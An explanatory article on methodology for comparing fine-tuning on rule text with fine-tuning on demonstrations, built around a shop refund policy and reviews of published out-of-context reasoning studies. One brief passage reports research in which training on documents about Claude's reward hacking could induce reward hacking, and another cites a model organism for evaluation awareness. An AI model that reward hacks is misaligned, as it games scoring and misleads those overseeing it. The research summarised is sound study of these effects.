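# How to compare fine-tuning on rule text with fine-tuning on demonstrations

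## What is being compared and what makes a comparison fair

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make a general model behave in a particular way, such as refusing certain requests or applying a company's policy to its customers. The training material can be rule text, meaning writing that states, explains or discusses the policy, or demonstrations, meaning sample inputs paired with responses that follow the policy. The choice matters a good deal for long behavioural documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, since no set of examples will cover every situation those documents address. Researchers have compared the two forms since about 2023, but their results conflict, partly because they compared different things.

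Most of the difficulties appear even with a small policy, such as "Refund within 30 days unless the customer has opened the item." That sentence is the rule text, and the demonstrations of the same policy might be three conversations.

| Customer's case | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Sealed kettle, bought 12 days ago | Grants the refund |
| Sealed headphones, bought 45 days ago | Declines |
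| Opened blender, bought 9 days ago | Declines |

Each row in the training file is a full exchange in which the customer explains the problem and the assistant answers in a sentence or two. The answers do not quote the policy. If they did, the demonstrations would contain rule text, and the comparison would mix the two forms.

### The two training losses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over tokens. For a rule text *r* of *n* tokens it is

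$$L_{\text{rule}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

and for a demonstration with input *x* and a response *y* of *m* tokens it is

$$L_{\text{demo}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Suppose the model gives the token "30" a probability of 0.2 after "Refund within". That token then adds 1.61 to the rule loss (using natural logarithms). After training raises the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The demonstration loss counts only the response tokens, as is usual in chat training, so the model reads the customer's message *x* but isn't trained to predict it. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same two losses, calling them declarative loss and execution loss, and puts a short context such as a task name before the rule.

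The rule loss measures only how well a model predicts the text of the policy, so two models can have the same rule loss and give customers opposite replies. A model could predict every word of the policy almost perfectly after the heading "Returns" and still answer the owner of the 45-day-old headphones exactly as it did before. Training on the text changes weights that also produce replies, so behaviour may well shift, but the loss does not require it to. Cook and colleagues tested this with short computer programs. Models trained only on the text of new programs were poor at working out those programs' outputs. They did much better if they had first been trained on both the text and worked examples of other programs.

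Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports the same gap in a production model, Gemini 3 Flash, trained to have chosen character traits. Early versions trained on documents about the traits got better at listing them but did not reliably show them in conversation.

Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model applies a rule from its training text that isn't in the prompt. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of the idea in *Taken out of context*, in which a training document influences the output despite having no obvious connection to the prompt. They also barred the model from writing out intermediate steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window,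 and notes that other definitions exist. The difference matters in practice for the refund policy. A model that first writes "the limit is 30 days" and then applies the limit has recalled the rule from training, but its reply shows the rule being applied. A comparison should fix whether models may write out steps like this, because doing so makes the task easier. Cook and colleagues got higher accuracy when their models wrote out the steps.

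A simpler alternative to training on the rule is to put it in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts through fine-tuning and in the prompt. On one dataset of invented celebrities, the model learned descriptions from names, then had to pick the name that fitted a description. It scored near zero after ordinary fine-tuning and near the maximum with the whole dataset in the prompt. The gap was smaller on other datasets, and it mostly closed when the researchers added inferences drawn from the data to the training set. Prompting is a useful baseline for testing rule text. If a model misapplies the refund policy even with the policy in the prompt, the fault lies in the task or the model and has little to do with the training method.

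### How rule text becomes training data

Fine-tuning on rule text usually means synthetic document fine-tuning rather than training on a single sentence. A language model writes many varied documents that convey the chosen facts or rules, and the target model trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one example. The researchers wrote a description of a fictional world with a set of key facts. For each fact, a generator produced 75 document types, 40 ideas for each type, and between 1 and 10 finished documents for each idea. That makes 3,000 ideas per fact, and about 16,500 documents if every count from 1 to 10 is equally likely. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on the documents for one pass. For the refund policy, this method would produce staff handbooks, consumer-advice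 columns, forum complaints and memos from head office, all consistent with the same rule.

Midtraining refers to the point in training when the model sees the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, define alignment midtraining as training a pretrained model on alignment-relevant documents, generally before supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and without the user-and-assistant format. Their model trains first on an even mix of synthetic documents and ordinary pretraining text, then on general instruction data that turns it into something like an assistant, and finally on demonstrations of the task. In practice, the term overlaps a lot with synthetic document fine-tuning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, use the latter term for training a base model on documents, which they follow with training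 on a small, general set of chat transcripts.

A base model trained only on documents does not yet hold a conversation, so even an arm (a training condition) labelled "rule text only" normally needs some chat training before anyone can test it. That chat data should contain no refund decisions. The documents themselves can also contain demonstrations. For example, a synthetic memo may describe a clerk refusing a refund for an opened blender, which is close to a demonstration. Baines and colleagues found many explicit demonstrations in their default document set and ran separate experiments with some of them removed.

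### Three different questions

"Does rule text work better than demonstrations?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

A developer with a fixed budget wants to know whether rule text or demonstrations work better for the same budget, so the experimenter has to say what counts towards it. In a closely parallel comparison, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) attributes earlier mixed results to a failure to meet three requirements: a precisely defined task, equal resources and a metric that means the same thing for both methods. The study gave both methods the same data and compared each at its best settings, since some earlier studies had stopped fine-tuning after a single pass and then judged it inadequate. Documents and conversations may likewise need different learning rates or numbers of passes,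 and a shared setting can favour one of them without the experimenter noticing.

The metric requirement rules out comparing the losses. A loss of 0.4 on the handbook and 0.9 on the replies doesn't show which model handles refunds better, because the two losses are computed on different strings. Ghosh and colleagues met a similar problem and replaced raw loss with a discrimination test, which checks whether the model gives valid strings a higher probability than nearly identical invalid ones. For refunds, one can show every model the same customer message and check whether it gives the correct reply a higher probability than the incorrect one, or let it answer and count correct decisions.

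Someone who already has demonstrations will care more about what rule text adds to them, which an experiment can measure by keeping the demonstrations fixed and varying only the text. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, compared models trained on demonstrations alone with models trained on the same demonstrations plus written statements. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, first trained GPT-4o on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, then trained it step by step to act like that chatbot, and found that it showed more of the characteristic behaviour in the second stage. Extra text also means extra training, so the comparison model should get an equal amount of unrelated text, as the control models of Baines and colleagues did. A positive result in this design shows that text helps, but not whether it is cheaper than more demonstrations or could replace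 them.

The remaining question is which method generalizes better once both models have reached the same ordinary behaviour. Suppose a million training tokens bring the demonstration model to 95% correct on everyday refund requests and the rule-text model to only 70%. The rule-text model then trains until it also reaches 95%, and both models are tested on requests unlike anything in training, such as a long email thread from which they have to work out the purchase date. If the rule-text model gets 85% of these right and the demonstration model 60%, rule text generalizes better, even though it took more tokens to reach ordinary competence. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder split of this kind between fine-tuning and in-context learning. Fine-tuning generally did better on strings from the training language, but the two performed equally well on other languages. Matching models at 100% requires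 care, because one may have only just reached that score while the other reached it much earlier in training.

### Information parity

The rule text and the demonstrations may not contain the same information, which complicates all three questions. Many rules fit the three conversations in the table. Any cutoff from 12 to 44 days grants the kettle refund and declines the headphones, so 33 whole-number cutoffs fit, including 30. The rule "Refund sealed kettles only" also fits.

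We can now test both models on a sealed toaster bought 25 days ago. Under the rule text, the customer gets a refund. Of the 33 cutoffs still consistent with the conversations, 20 would allow the refund and 13 would not, so a model trained only on the conversations could decline it without contradicting its training data. If the rule-text model scores higher on such cases, the reason may simply be that its training data contained the answer. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with a stated preference for cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or a view only about cheese.

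Background knowledge also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Thirty days is a common limit for returns, so a model could guess it without learning anything from either form. A 23-day limit would make a better experiment. Baines and colleagues used a fictional shipping world, and Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words, largely to keep out such knowledge.

One fix is to add demonstrations until they contain the missing information. If the rule has a cutoff, a sealed item granted on day 30 and another declined on day 31 would establish it. These examples would not exclude a rule that covers only sealed kitchen goods. No finite set of examples excludes every alternative rule, so demonstrations can be judged equivalent to the rule text only relative to a list of candidate rules. The experimenter should write down that list and check each test case against every rule on it before training.

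Another option is to leave the materials unequal and sort the test cases by which material settles them. Cases that both the text and the demonstrations settle allow a direct comparison of the two methods. Only the text settles some cases, such as the toaster, and only demonstrations settle others. For example, the policy sentence leaves unclear whether slitting the outer carton counts as opening the item, but one conversation could show how the shop treats it. An average score over all the cases depends mainly on how many of each kind the test happens to include.

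The imbalance biases a comparison of how efficiently a model learns from each form, but it isn't a flaw if the question is what rule text adds, because the toaster is then the case of interest. Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o on invented ciphers, which replace letters by shifting them along the alphabet. They used either program code that covered every shift or examples concentrated on a few shifts. The model trained on the skewed examples did worse as the shift moved away from the common ones, and training on code and examples together worked best. Real demonstration sets are often skewed like this, so the advantage of code has practical value, but the experiment does not show that a model learns more from code than from examples carrying equal information.

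### What else can differ between arms

Even when both arms contain the same information, they can differ in several ways unrelated to the choice between rules and examples. One is the amount of training data, which can be measured in more than one way. Only about 2% of the tokens in Baines and colleagues' demonstrations belonged to the response, so files of equal size would have very unequal numbers of predicted tokens.

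The format of training data can affect results separately from its content. In *FineInstructions*, Patel and Raffel (2026) turned pretraining documents into instruction-and-answer pairs and trained models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. The models trained on pairs did better on benchmarks of free-form answers than those trained in the standard way. A rule-text arm made of documents and a demonstration arm made of chats therefore differ in format as well as content, and the usual tests are chats, the same format as the demonstration arm.

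Whether rule text appears to work at all can depend on how much its wording varies. Berglund and colleagues held the dataset size fixed and got almost no correct behaviour when the descriptions were repeated verbatim, but a clear effect when a tenth of the copies were paraphrases. A study that repeats one refund sentence ten thousand times therefore tests a weak version of the method.

The results of fine-tuning on demonstrations depend a lot on who wrote the responses and under what instructions. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically, and its rate of misconduct on related tests fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses were generated under extra instructions that drew out more ethical reasoning, although the assistant declined in both sets of transcripts.

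The starting model matters too, even when every arm shares it. Google DeepMind had trouble when it further trained a chat model on documents, because the documents could damage skills the model had learned in chat training. Some of its safety tests rewarded a model for refusing to use a tool, so a model that had forgotten how to call tools could look the same as one that had declined on principle.

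## Fictional chatbots and medical refusals: early tests of learning from descriptions

Two experiments from 2023 directly tested whether a language model acts on descriptions seen only in training. They used GPT-3, LLaMA-1 and Llama-2, which are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The designs are more useful today. One separates the effect of repeating a rule from the effect of rewording it, and the other sets written statements against demonstrations and measures how far the statements shift the model.

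### Seven chatbots with no examples

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with a name and one habit. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The training data described these habits but contained no example replies from any of the seven. At test time, the prompt named a chatbot and gave an input, such as a question to Pangolin about the weather, and the model had to reply as that chatbot would. The score was the share of correct replies over 100 inputs per chatbot, averaged across the seven.

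In the first version, each description was a single sentence, and the training set held 300 identical copies of it. After fine-tuning, GPT-3-175B, the largest model in the study, got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before. Training for one pass over the data worked better than training for five. The researchers attributed even this small improvement over the 2% baseline to noise in the automatic grading of one of the seven tasks.

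The researchers then made two changes. They had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, so that a plain statement about Pangolin and German might become "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that no rewording contained an example of the task. They also added three more chatbots, each with descriptions and 50 demonstrations. The model could learn from these three that a description predicts how a chatbot behaves, while the original seven still had no demonstrations.

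| Mean accuracy of GPT-3-175B on the seven chatbots | No demonstrations | Demonstrations of three other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of each description | At most 6% | About 0% |
| 300 rewordings of each description | 17% | 37% |

The demonstrations added 20 points for a model trained on rewordings but had no effect on one trained on identical copies. Researchers who tested only identical copies would have concluded that demonstrations of other chatbots are useless. The 6% figure is the best result from up to five passes, while the other figures come from a single pass, but this difference favours the identical copies.

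The demonstrations also contained some rule text. In each one, the chatbot wrote a line of thought before replying, for example that it was Oryx and so had to respond in French. The model could therefore learn to recall a description before acting on it. The main test prompt included no cue for this step, and the researchers found no such lines in the ten outputs they checked for each task. When they used the format of the demonstrations as the test prompt, accuracy rose from 37% to 42%.

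The average covers seven very different habits, and scores varied widely among them. With rewordings and demonstrations, GPT-3-175B scored 100% on Quokka's fixed sentence, about 70% on antonyms and about 60% on calling codes. It scored about 10% on two other tasks and zero on answering in German and on giving deliberately wrong answers. A perfect score on one habit adds 14 points to the average, so the 17% for rewordings alone could come almost entirely from a memorized sentence. A refund policy is more like the calling codes, because the right reply depends on what the customer says.

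The model may have learned something about Pangolin even though it scored zero for German. Even small models could recall the descriptions, which was easier than acting on them. Average accuracy across the seven chatbots ranged from 5% to 42%, depending on the wording of the test prompt. In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance by the company that made it, and the model had to combine two documents to find the habit. The best average in this version was 9%, yet under one prompt GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Models did better on these tasks when the instruction was in the prompt than after training on it.

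A further experiment suggests that even a weak effect from descriptions can matter in later training. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the descriptions and then trained it by reinforcement learning to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for positive sentiment plus 10 points for writing in German, which the English prompt did not mention. After 500 steps the model wrote in German 88% of the time and its average reward was 9.16. A control model, trained on the same data without the Pangolin descriptions, never earned the bonus and ended with an average reward of 0.94. In the ordinary test LLaMA-7B had answered as Pangolin in German only 9% of the time, but an occasional German reply was probably enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

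### Statements against demonstrations

None of the seven chatbots had demonstrations that contradicted its description, but Meinke and Evans built such a conflict into their training data. They took 16 body parts and 16 household objects and wrote questions about problems with each, such as an infected ear or a broken chair. In the demonstrations, the assistant refused to help with body parts, starting with "Sorry", and gave advice about objects, starting with "Sure". In each run, they held out four body parts and four objects at random, which left 24 demonstrations for training.

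The model also trained on statements about the eight held-out items, outside the chat format. The statements told chatbots to give advice on half of these items in each group and to refuse on the other half. Half of the statements contradicted the pattern in the demonstrations, such as one recommending advice about knees, and the rest agreed with it. GPT-4 supplied 200 phrasings for each direction because the chatbot experiment had shown that rewording mattered. The comparison model, also Llama-2 7B Chat, trained on the 24 demonstrations alone.

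Their measure is the direction-adjusted effect, or DAE. For a held-out item *x* it is

$$\mathrm{DAE}_x = s_x \left[ \log \frac{p_M(\text{advice} \mid x)}{p_M(\text{refusal} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_D(\text{advice} \mid x)}{p_D(\text{refusal} \mid x)} \right].$$

Here *M* is the model trained on demonstrations and statements, and *D* is the model trained on demonstrations only. The sign *s* is +1 if the statements about *x* recommended advice and −1 if they recommended refusal. Each logarithm is the log-odds of advice over refusal, which the researchers approximated with the model's preference for "Sure" over "Sorry" as the first token. A positive DAE means the statements shifted the model toward the response they recommended.

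Suppose the statements recommend giving advice about knees, and the probability of "Sure" rises from 1% to 2%. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, so the DAE is about 0.70. If the statements instead recommend refusing to discuss lamps, and the probability of "Sure" falls from 89% to 85%, the log-odds fall by 0.36. The sign is reversed for refusals, so the DAE is +0.36. These values are in nats because the logarithms are natural.

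Over 20 runs, the mean effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. The effect is probably real, because the interval excludes zero, but its practical size depends on where the model started. The paper's formula for the mean sums the effects over items, but the procedure it describes averages over prompts within each run, and the result only makes sense as an average.

A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by *e*^0.58, or about 1.79. On body parts, the demonstration-only model gave "Sure" a median probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The shift raises the odds to 1.79 to 99, a probability of about 1.8%. Meinke and Evans state that the shift is equivalent to moving from 1% to 3%, but that would take 1.12 nats, and even the top of their confidence interval only reaches 2.5%. On objects, where the median was 89%, a shift of the same size towards refusal lowers it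 to about 82%. At these starting points, the statements would rarely change what the assistant did.

The comparison model read no extra text, so the two models differed in the amount of training as well as in content. The balance of the statements helps with this problem, because each group had equal numbers of items with positive and negative signs. If the extra training alone made the model 0.3 nats more inclined to say "Sure" to everything, items with a positive sign would gain 0.3 and items with a negative sign would lose 0.3, leaving the average unchanged. A shift that affected only body parts would cancel too. The balance therefore partly substitutes for a control arm trained on unrelated text.

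It also bears on a later account of how fine-tuning produces such effects. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that on several tasks fine-tuning essentially added one fixed direction to the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B. In a model trained to make cautious choices, this direction made the model more cautious in general. A uniform push towards giving advice would produce a DAE of zero, so the Llama-2 model must have learned something about particular items. However, Wang and colleagues studied tasks that models learn from examples, and it is still unknown whether learning from descriptions works through a similar mechanism.

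The model could still have learned only shallow associations about particular items. If "knee" often appears near "advice" in training, a model might become more likely to give advice about knees without learning the instruction. Meinke and Evans examined this problem in a second task, where models wrote short profiles of teachers from different countries. In the demonstrations, about 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Statements about held-out countries described nearly all teachers there as men, or nearly all as women.

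For Llama-2 7B, the effect in this task was 1.46 nats, enough to raise a probability of 20% to about 52%. In one variation, the researchers replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "men" and "women", so that the words the model had to produce never appeared beside the country's name. The effect fell to 1.06 nats. It fell to 0.35 when they trained on statements about countries and then asked for a teacher from the capital city. Simple word matching therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although the drops suggest that close overlap in wording contributed. In the basic version, the effect was 0.31 nats for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 for the largest, a modest gain for a model several hundred times larger.

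### Copies, rewordings, inferences and worked cases

Meinke and Evans always used 200 phrasings and never tested identical copies, so their results cannot show whether rewording was necessary. The chatbot experiment compared the two, and that comparison is the most useful control to carry over into later work. An experimenter who trains on varied documents should also train on the same number of identical ones, because otherwise a benefit from varied text looks like a benefit from stating the rule.

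"Varied text" can itself mean several things, which are easy to tell apart with the refund policy.

| Added text | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | The policy sentence again | More training on the same words |
| Rewordings | "You have 30 days to return an item, as long as it is still sealed." | The same rule in other words and another order |
| Drawn-out inferences | "Opening the box ends the right to a refund, even on the first day." | A conclusion that the model would otherwise have to reach itself |
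| Worked cases | "The toaster was sealed and 25 days old, so the shop refunded it." | The rule applied to particular facts |

Worked cases are so close to demonstrations that a rule-text arm containing them no longer tests whether a model can act on a stated rule without examples. Adding rewordings of the rule interferes least with this test, though a generator asked for variety can easily include an example. Checking the chatbot descriptions by hand guarded against this.

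Newer models show a similar gap between copies and rewordings. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. A large gap between the two scores means the model can repeat the fact but often fails to use it.

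The gap was 27.4 percentage points after 192 training steps on one repeated statement, and 5.4 points after the same number of steps on 24 different prompts that only asked for or restated the fact. The varied prompts contained no worked applications, so the model had not simply seen the test conclusions in training. Training longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. O'Neill and colleagues matched the number of steps but not the size of the resulting change to the weights, and they note that repeating one sentence changes the weights more. This could explain some of the difference.

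Training on paraphrases of a description is not always enough. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items and tested Qwen 2.5 models on their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a test question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The researchers had the model generate its own training material with the news item in its prompt. On the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases were ineffective, while written-out implications and question-answer pairs both produced large gains, with the question-answer pairs working best. On mathematics and coding, these pairs brought larger models close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt.

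These results conflict less than they appear to. Several of the chatbots needed only a skill that GPT-3 already had, such as giving an antonym, so the description only had to identify the skill. Addiplication requires calculating with a new rule. Training on rewordings may be enough for a model to connect a name with a familiar behaviour, but not to carry out an unfamiliar procedure. Self-made questions and answers also resemble the test questions much more than paraphrases do, and *New News* does not separate the benefit of practising the format from the benefit of the worked-out content.

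Lampinen and colleagues tested two ways of generating extra training text. Their local method gave a model one sentence at a time and asked for rewordings and simple logical equivalents, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yields "zax are shorter than trillips". Their global method put the whole training set in the prompt and asked the model what a given document implied when combined with the others. On a set of about 2,200 invented encyclopaedia-style documents, each method improved on fine-tuning without the extra text, and the global method generally did slightly better. Neither helped much with categories that the training data mentioned in only one fact, where every other property had to be inferred from the parent category.

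With additions of this kind, part of the reasoning happens before training. Ordinary fine-tuning had failed on questions that reverse a trained statement, and the local method adds reversed statements to the training set, so a model that then passes the test may only need to remember them. A developer will be happy with that, because the extra work happens during data generation and the deployed model behaves better. A researcher asking whether models can draw conclusions from trained text should leave some inferences out of the added material and score those separately. In the refund example, the researcher might train on the inference about opened boxes and test an inference about gift receipts.

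Added text also has to be relevant, and a good design checks this by testing irrelevant text too. Lampinen and colleagues taught models an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions from eight examples. Accuracy improved when each answer came after a short remark identifying the types of expression involved. It did not improve as much with random statements about mathematics, or with the same remarks placed after the answer. They suggest that the remarks may have helped mostly at test time, when the model wrote one before answering, rather than by changing what it learned in training.

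The arrangement of the documents matters too. When Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each training conversation and the questions and answers after it, the model learned almost nothing from them. They attribute this to the model being able to predict the answers from the news it has just read, which leaves little training signal in the answers. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting documents into separate sentences consistently helped when the documents contained generated additions, and they give a similar explanation. A synthetic staff handbook that states the refund policy on page one and works through cases on page two could have the same problem. Putting the policy and the cases in separate documents is an easy fix to test.

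Repetition has a better record with worked solutions than with bare statements. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes recipes that train a reasoning model for 5 or 15 passes over a thousand worked solutions or fewer. The repetition seems harmless and sometimes helpful when the model is tested right after this training, but it leaves the skill more fragile under later fine-tuning. Repeating rule text and demonstrations the same number of times may therefore put the rule text at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would vary the wording of the rules and the content of the cases, and report how often the model saw each exact string.

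### How to word a prohibition

Many policies consist largely of prohibitions, and a prohibition can name either the required act or the forbidden one. For example, "decline refunds on opened items" and "never refund opened items" require the same behaviour. The second puts "refund" right beside "opened items", so a model that learned mainly from which words occur together could become more likely to grant those refunds.

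Meinke and Evans prompted for both "always refuse" and "never agree" wordings when generating refusal statements. In the teacher task, half of the statements affirmed one sex and half denied the other, so that "almost all teachers are men" and "almost no teachers are women" supported the same conclusion. The two halves would have pushed a model that ignored negation in opposite directions. The overall effect was positive, so the model was not simply counting words. But the two halves always appeared together, so the affirmative statements may have produced the whole effect. Ruling that out would require an arm trained only on the negated statements.

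There is some reason to expect models to have trouble with prohibitions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models pairs of questions with and without a negation. In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer to both, such as "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The models tend to process a negation by suppressing the original answer, and they still give that answer when the suppression is too weak. These models had the negation in the prompt as they answered. A model that has seen a prohibition only in training might do worse, but that would have to be tested separately.

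Results from a different kind of training seem to point the other way. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B models on preferences between replies, using principles from a constitution to guide which reply counted as better. The trained models did better than their starting model on several negatively framed principles, such as avoiding aggression or medical advice, but worse on many positively framed ones, such as putting humanity first. However, the negative principles on which they did well were mostly specific, and the positive ones on which they did badly were mostly abstract, so the results don't clearly separate the effect of wording from that of content. The lowest score was on a negatively framed principle about ethical sensitivity. The study also used the principles to choose between replies rather than training the models on the text of the principles.

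A related difficulty is that training on documents about unwanted behaviour may encourage it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text that discussed, but did not demonstrate, Claude's tendency to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. This training could increase or decrease reward hacking, though the researchers describe the work as preliminary. Similarly, an article explaining that some shop assistants wrongly refund opened goods might discourage the practice or make it seem normal.

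For the refund policy, one arm could train only on documents that say to decline refunds on opened items, and another only on documents that say never to grant such refunds. Both arms need the same number of documents and equally varied wording. The test should include both sealed and opened items, because otherwise a model that had only become more likely to refuse would appear to have understood the prohibition.

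## One program text against a hundred worked examples: how to count the training budget

An experimenter can match two arms that train on documents by giving each the same number of documents, but matching documents against conversations requires deciding how many conversations a document is worth. The 2026 version of Cook and colleagues' paper, whose subtitle begins "An Instruction is Worth 100 Examples", gives an estimate based on short computer programs. It is a reasonable estimate for one additional rule, but it excludes a training stage that used 3,000 examples, and it changes a lot with the unit of counting.

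### Programming by Backprop

Backpropagation computes how each of a model's weights should change during training. Programming by Backprop uses it to put a program into the weights. The model trains on the program's code and later has to give the output for a particular input without the code in its prompt. Code suits this comparison because a program is a complete rule and each run of it is a demonstration.

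Cook and colleagues generated 1,000 small Python programs from arithmetic operations, loops and conditions, and gave them invented names. One of them, Blaankle, doubles its input and removes any minus sign, so −7 gives 14. Before training, the models could not have seen these programs, and every model scored zero.

The main experiment used 200 programs. For the 100 training programs, the model saw the code and 30 executions, each consisting of a question about one input and the answer. For the 100 test programs, it saw only the code. The researchers arranged this material in two orders, which they call the proactive and retroactive curricula.

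| | Proactive, stage one | Proactive, stage two | Retroactive, stage one | Retroactive, stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programs | Code and executions | – | Code | Executions |
| Test programs | – | Code | Code | – |

In the proactive order, the model learns how code relates to output and then reads new code, whereas in the retroactive order it reads all the code first and then practises on the training programs. The practice stage used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with the latter giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning tended to make the model memorize the training executions before any skill carried over to the test programs.

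With the proactive curriculum, Qwen3-14B gave the right output for the test programs 37% of the time. With either stage alone, accuracy was low or negligible. The failure of stage two alone is more informative for anyone planning to train on rule text, because Qwen3 can run a short program placed in its prompt. Even after the full curriculum, the model was less accurate than when the program was in its prompt.

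Practice and reading do not strictly need separate stages. When Cook and colleagues mixed the material into one stage for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy approached that of the two-stage version as they added more reworded copies of the test code. They suggest that the early copies are wasted because the model trains on them before it has learned how code relates to outputs.

The result is hard to apply to a company policy for two reasons. First, the code appeared as the answer to a request for a Python function, under 20 different request templates, so the "rule text" was already in a chat format. This removes a format difference that usually confounds comparisons with demonstrations, but it makes the result weak evidence about training on articles and memos. Second, plain English descriptions of the same programs worked less well than code, though the gap was smaller for larger models. A refund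 policy is written in English, so the result for code may overstate how many worked examples the policy text can replace.

### Who pays for stage one

To find how many executions one program text could replace, Cook and colleagues took models that had finished stage one and trained some on the code of each test program and others on executions of it. Training on one program text worked at least as well as training on up to 100 executions, whether the models wrote out their steps or answered directly.

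Both groups had been through stage one, which the researchers included to make the comparison fair. It is fair for measuring how much training a model that already has the skill needs to learn one more rule. But a developer starting from an ordinary model would need stage one for rule text to work well, since it barely works otherwise, while examples can presumably teach a program by themselves. Cook and colleagues acknowledge this by calling stage one an amortised cost, meaning one that the developer incurs once and spreads over all later rules.

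Stage one contains 100 × 30 = 3,000 executions. If we charge them only to the rule-text route, and each new rule then saves 100 examples, the two routes cost the same at

$$N = \frac{3{,}000}{100} = 30 \text{ new rules.}$$

| New rules to teach | Examples needed with rule text | Examples needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
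| 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

For the 100 test programs in the experiment, the number of training examples therefore falls by a factor of a little over three. The table excludes program texts from the count, but counting each text in either stage as one example moves the break-even point only slightly, to 32 rules.

A bigger assumption is that the example-trained model would have done equally well without stage one. Stage one may have helped that model too, since it gave practice in arithmetic and in the answer format. The break-even point falls to 15 rules if the model would have needed 200 examples per program without stage one, and rises to 60 if 50 would have been enough. Testing the assumption would require another arm, trained only on executions of the test programs.

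The size of stage one is also partly a choice. Cook and colleagues varied the number of training programs for Llama models and found that an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 100 programs to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 800. At 30 executions each, 800 programs come to 24,000 executions, so the small model would break even only at 240 rules. But a single stage one may serve quite different rules. In the cipher experiment, GPT-4o practised on Leetcode problems, which are standard programming exercises, and then learned ciphers from code that implements them. The researchers did not test whether practice on programs would also prepare a model to apply a refund policy.

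The figure of "up to 100" examples may not hold for other rules. In the first version of the study, inputs ran from −50 to 49, so 100 different examples would have covered everything a program does. For a rule with many more possible inputs, matching one program text could take more examples, or fewer if a few well-chosen ones were enough to reveal the rule. The figure also applies to a modest level of accuracy. A developer who needs 95% cannot assume that it stays the same, because the last few percentage points may depend on examples of awkward cases.

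The researchers trained with a single seed in the first version. The confidence intervals in both versions measure variation across repeated answers from a trained model, so they do not show how much a second training run would have changed the result.

### Examples that bunch together

A hundred examples teach less when most of them show the same thing. A shop's chat logs might contain hundreds of refunds in the first week and almost none near day 30. The demonstrations in the cipher experiment had the same kind of imbalance, and training on code prepared GPT-4o for unusual shifts better than they did. One of the three ciphers, called Alice, moves each letter by a fixed shift plus the letter's position in the text. With a shift of 3, and counting positions from zero, "cab" becomes "feg". The demonstrations imitated web text, where a shift of 13 is by far the best-known version of a simple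 cipher.

Both models did better at very low and very high shifts, which leave letters close to where they started and are easier to compute, so some of the unevenness does not come from training. The mixture of code and demonstrations did best. Cook and colleagues think the code corrected the bias while the demonstrations helped the model carry out the steps.

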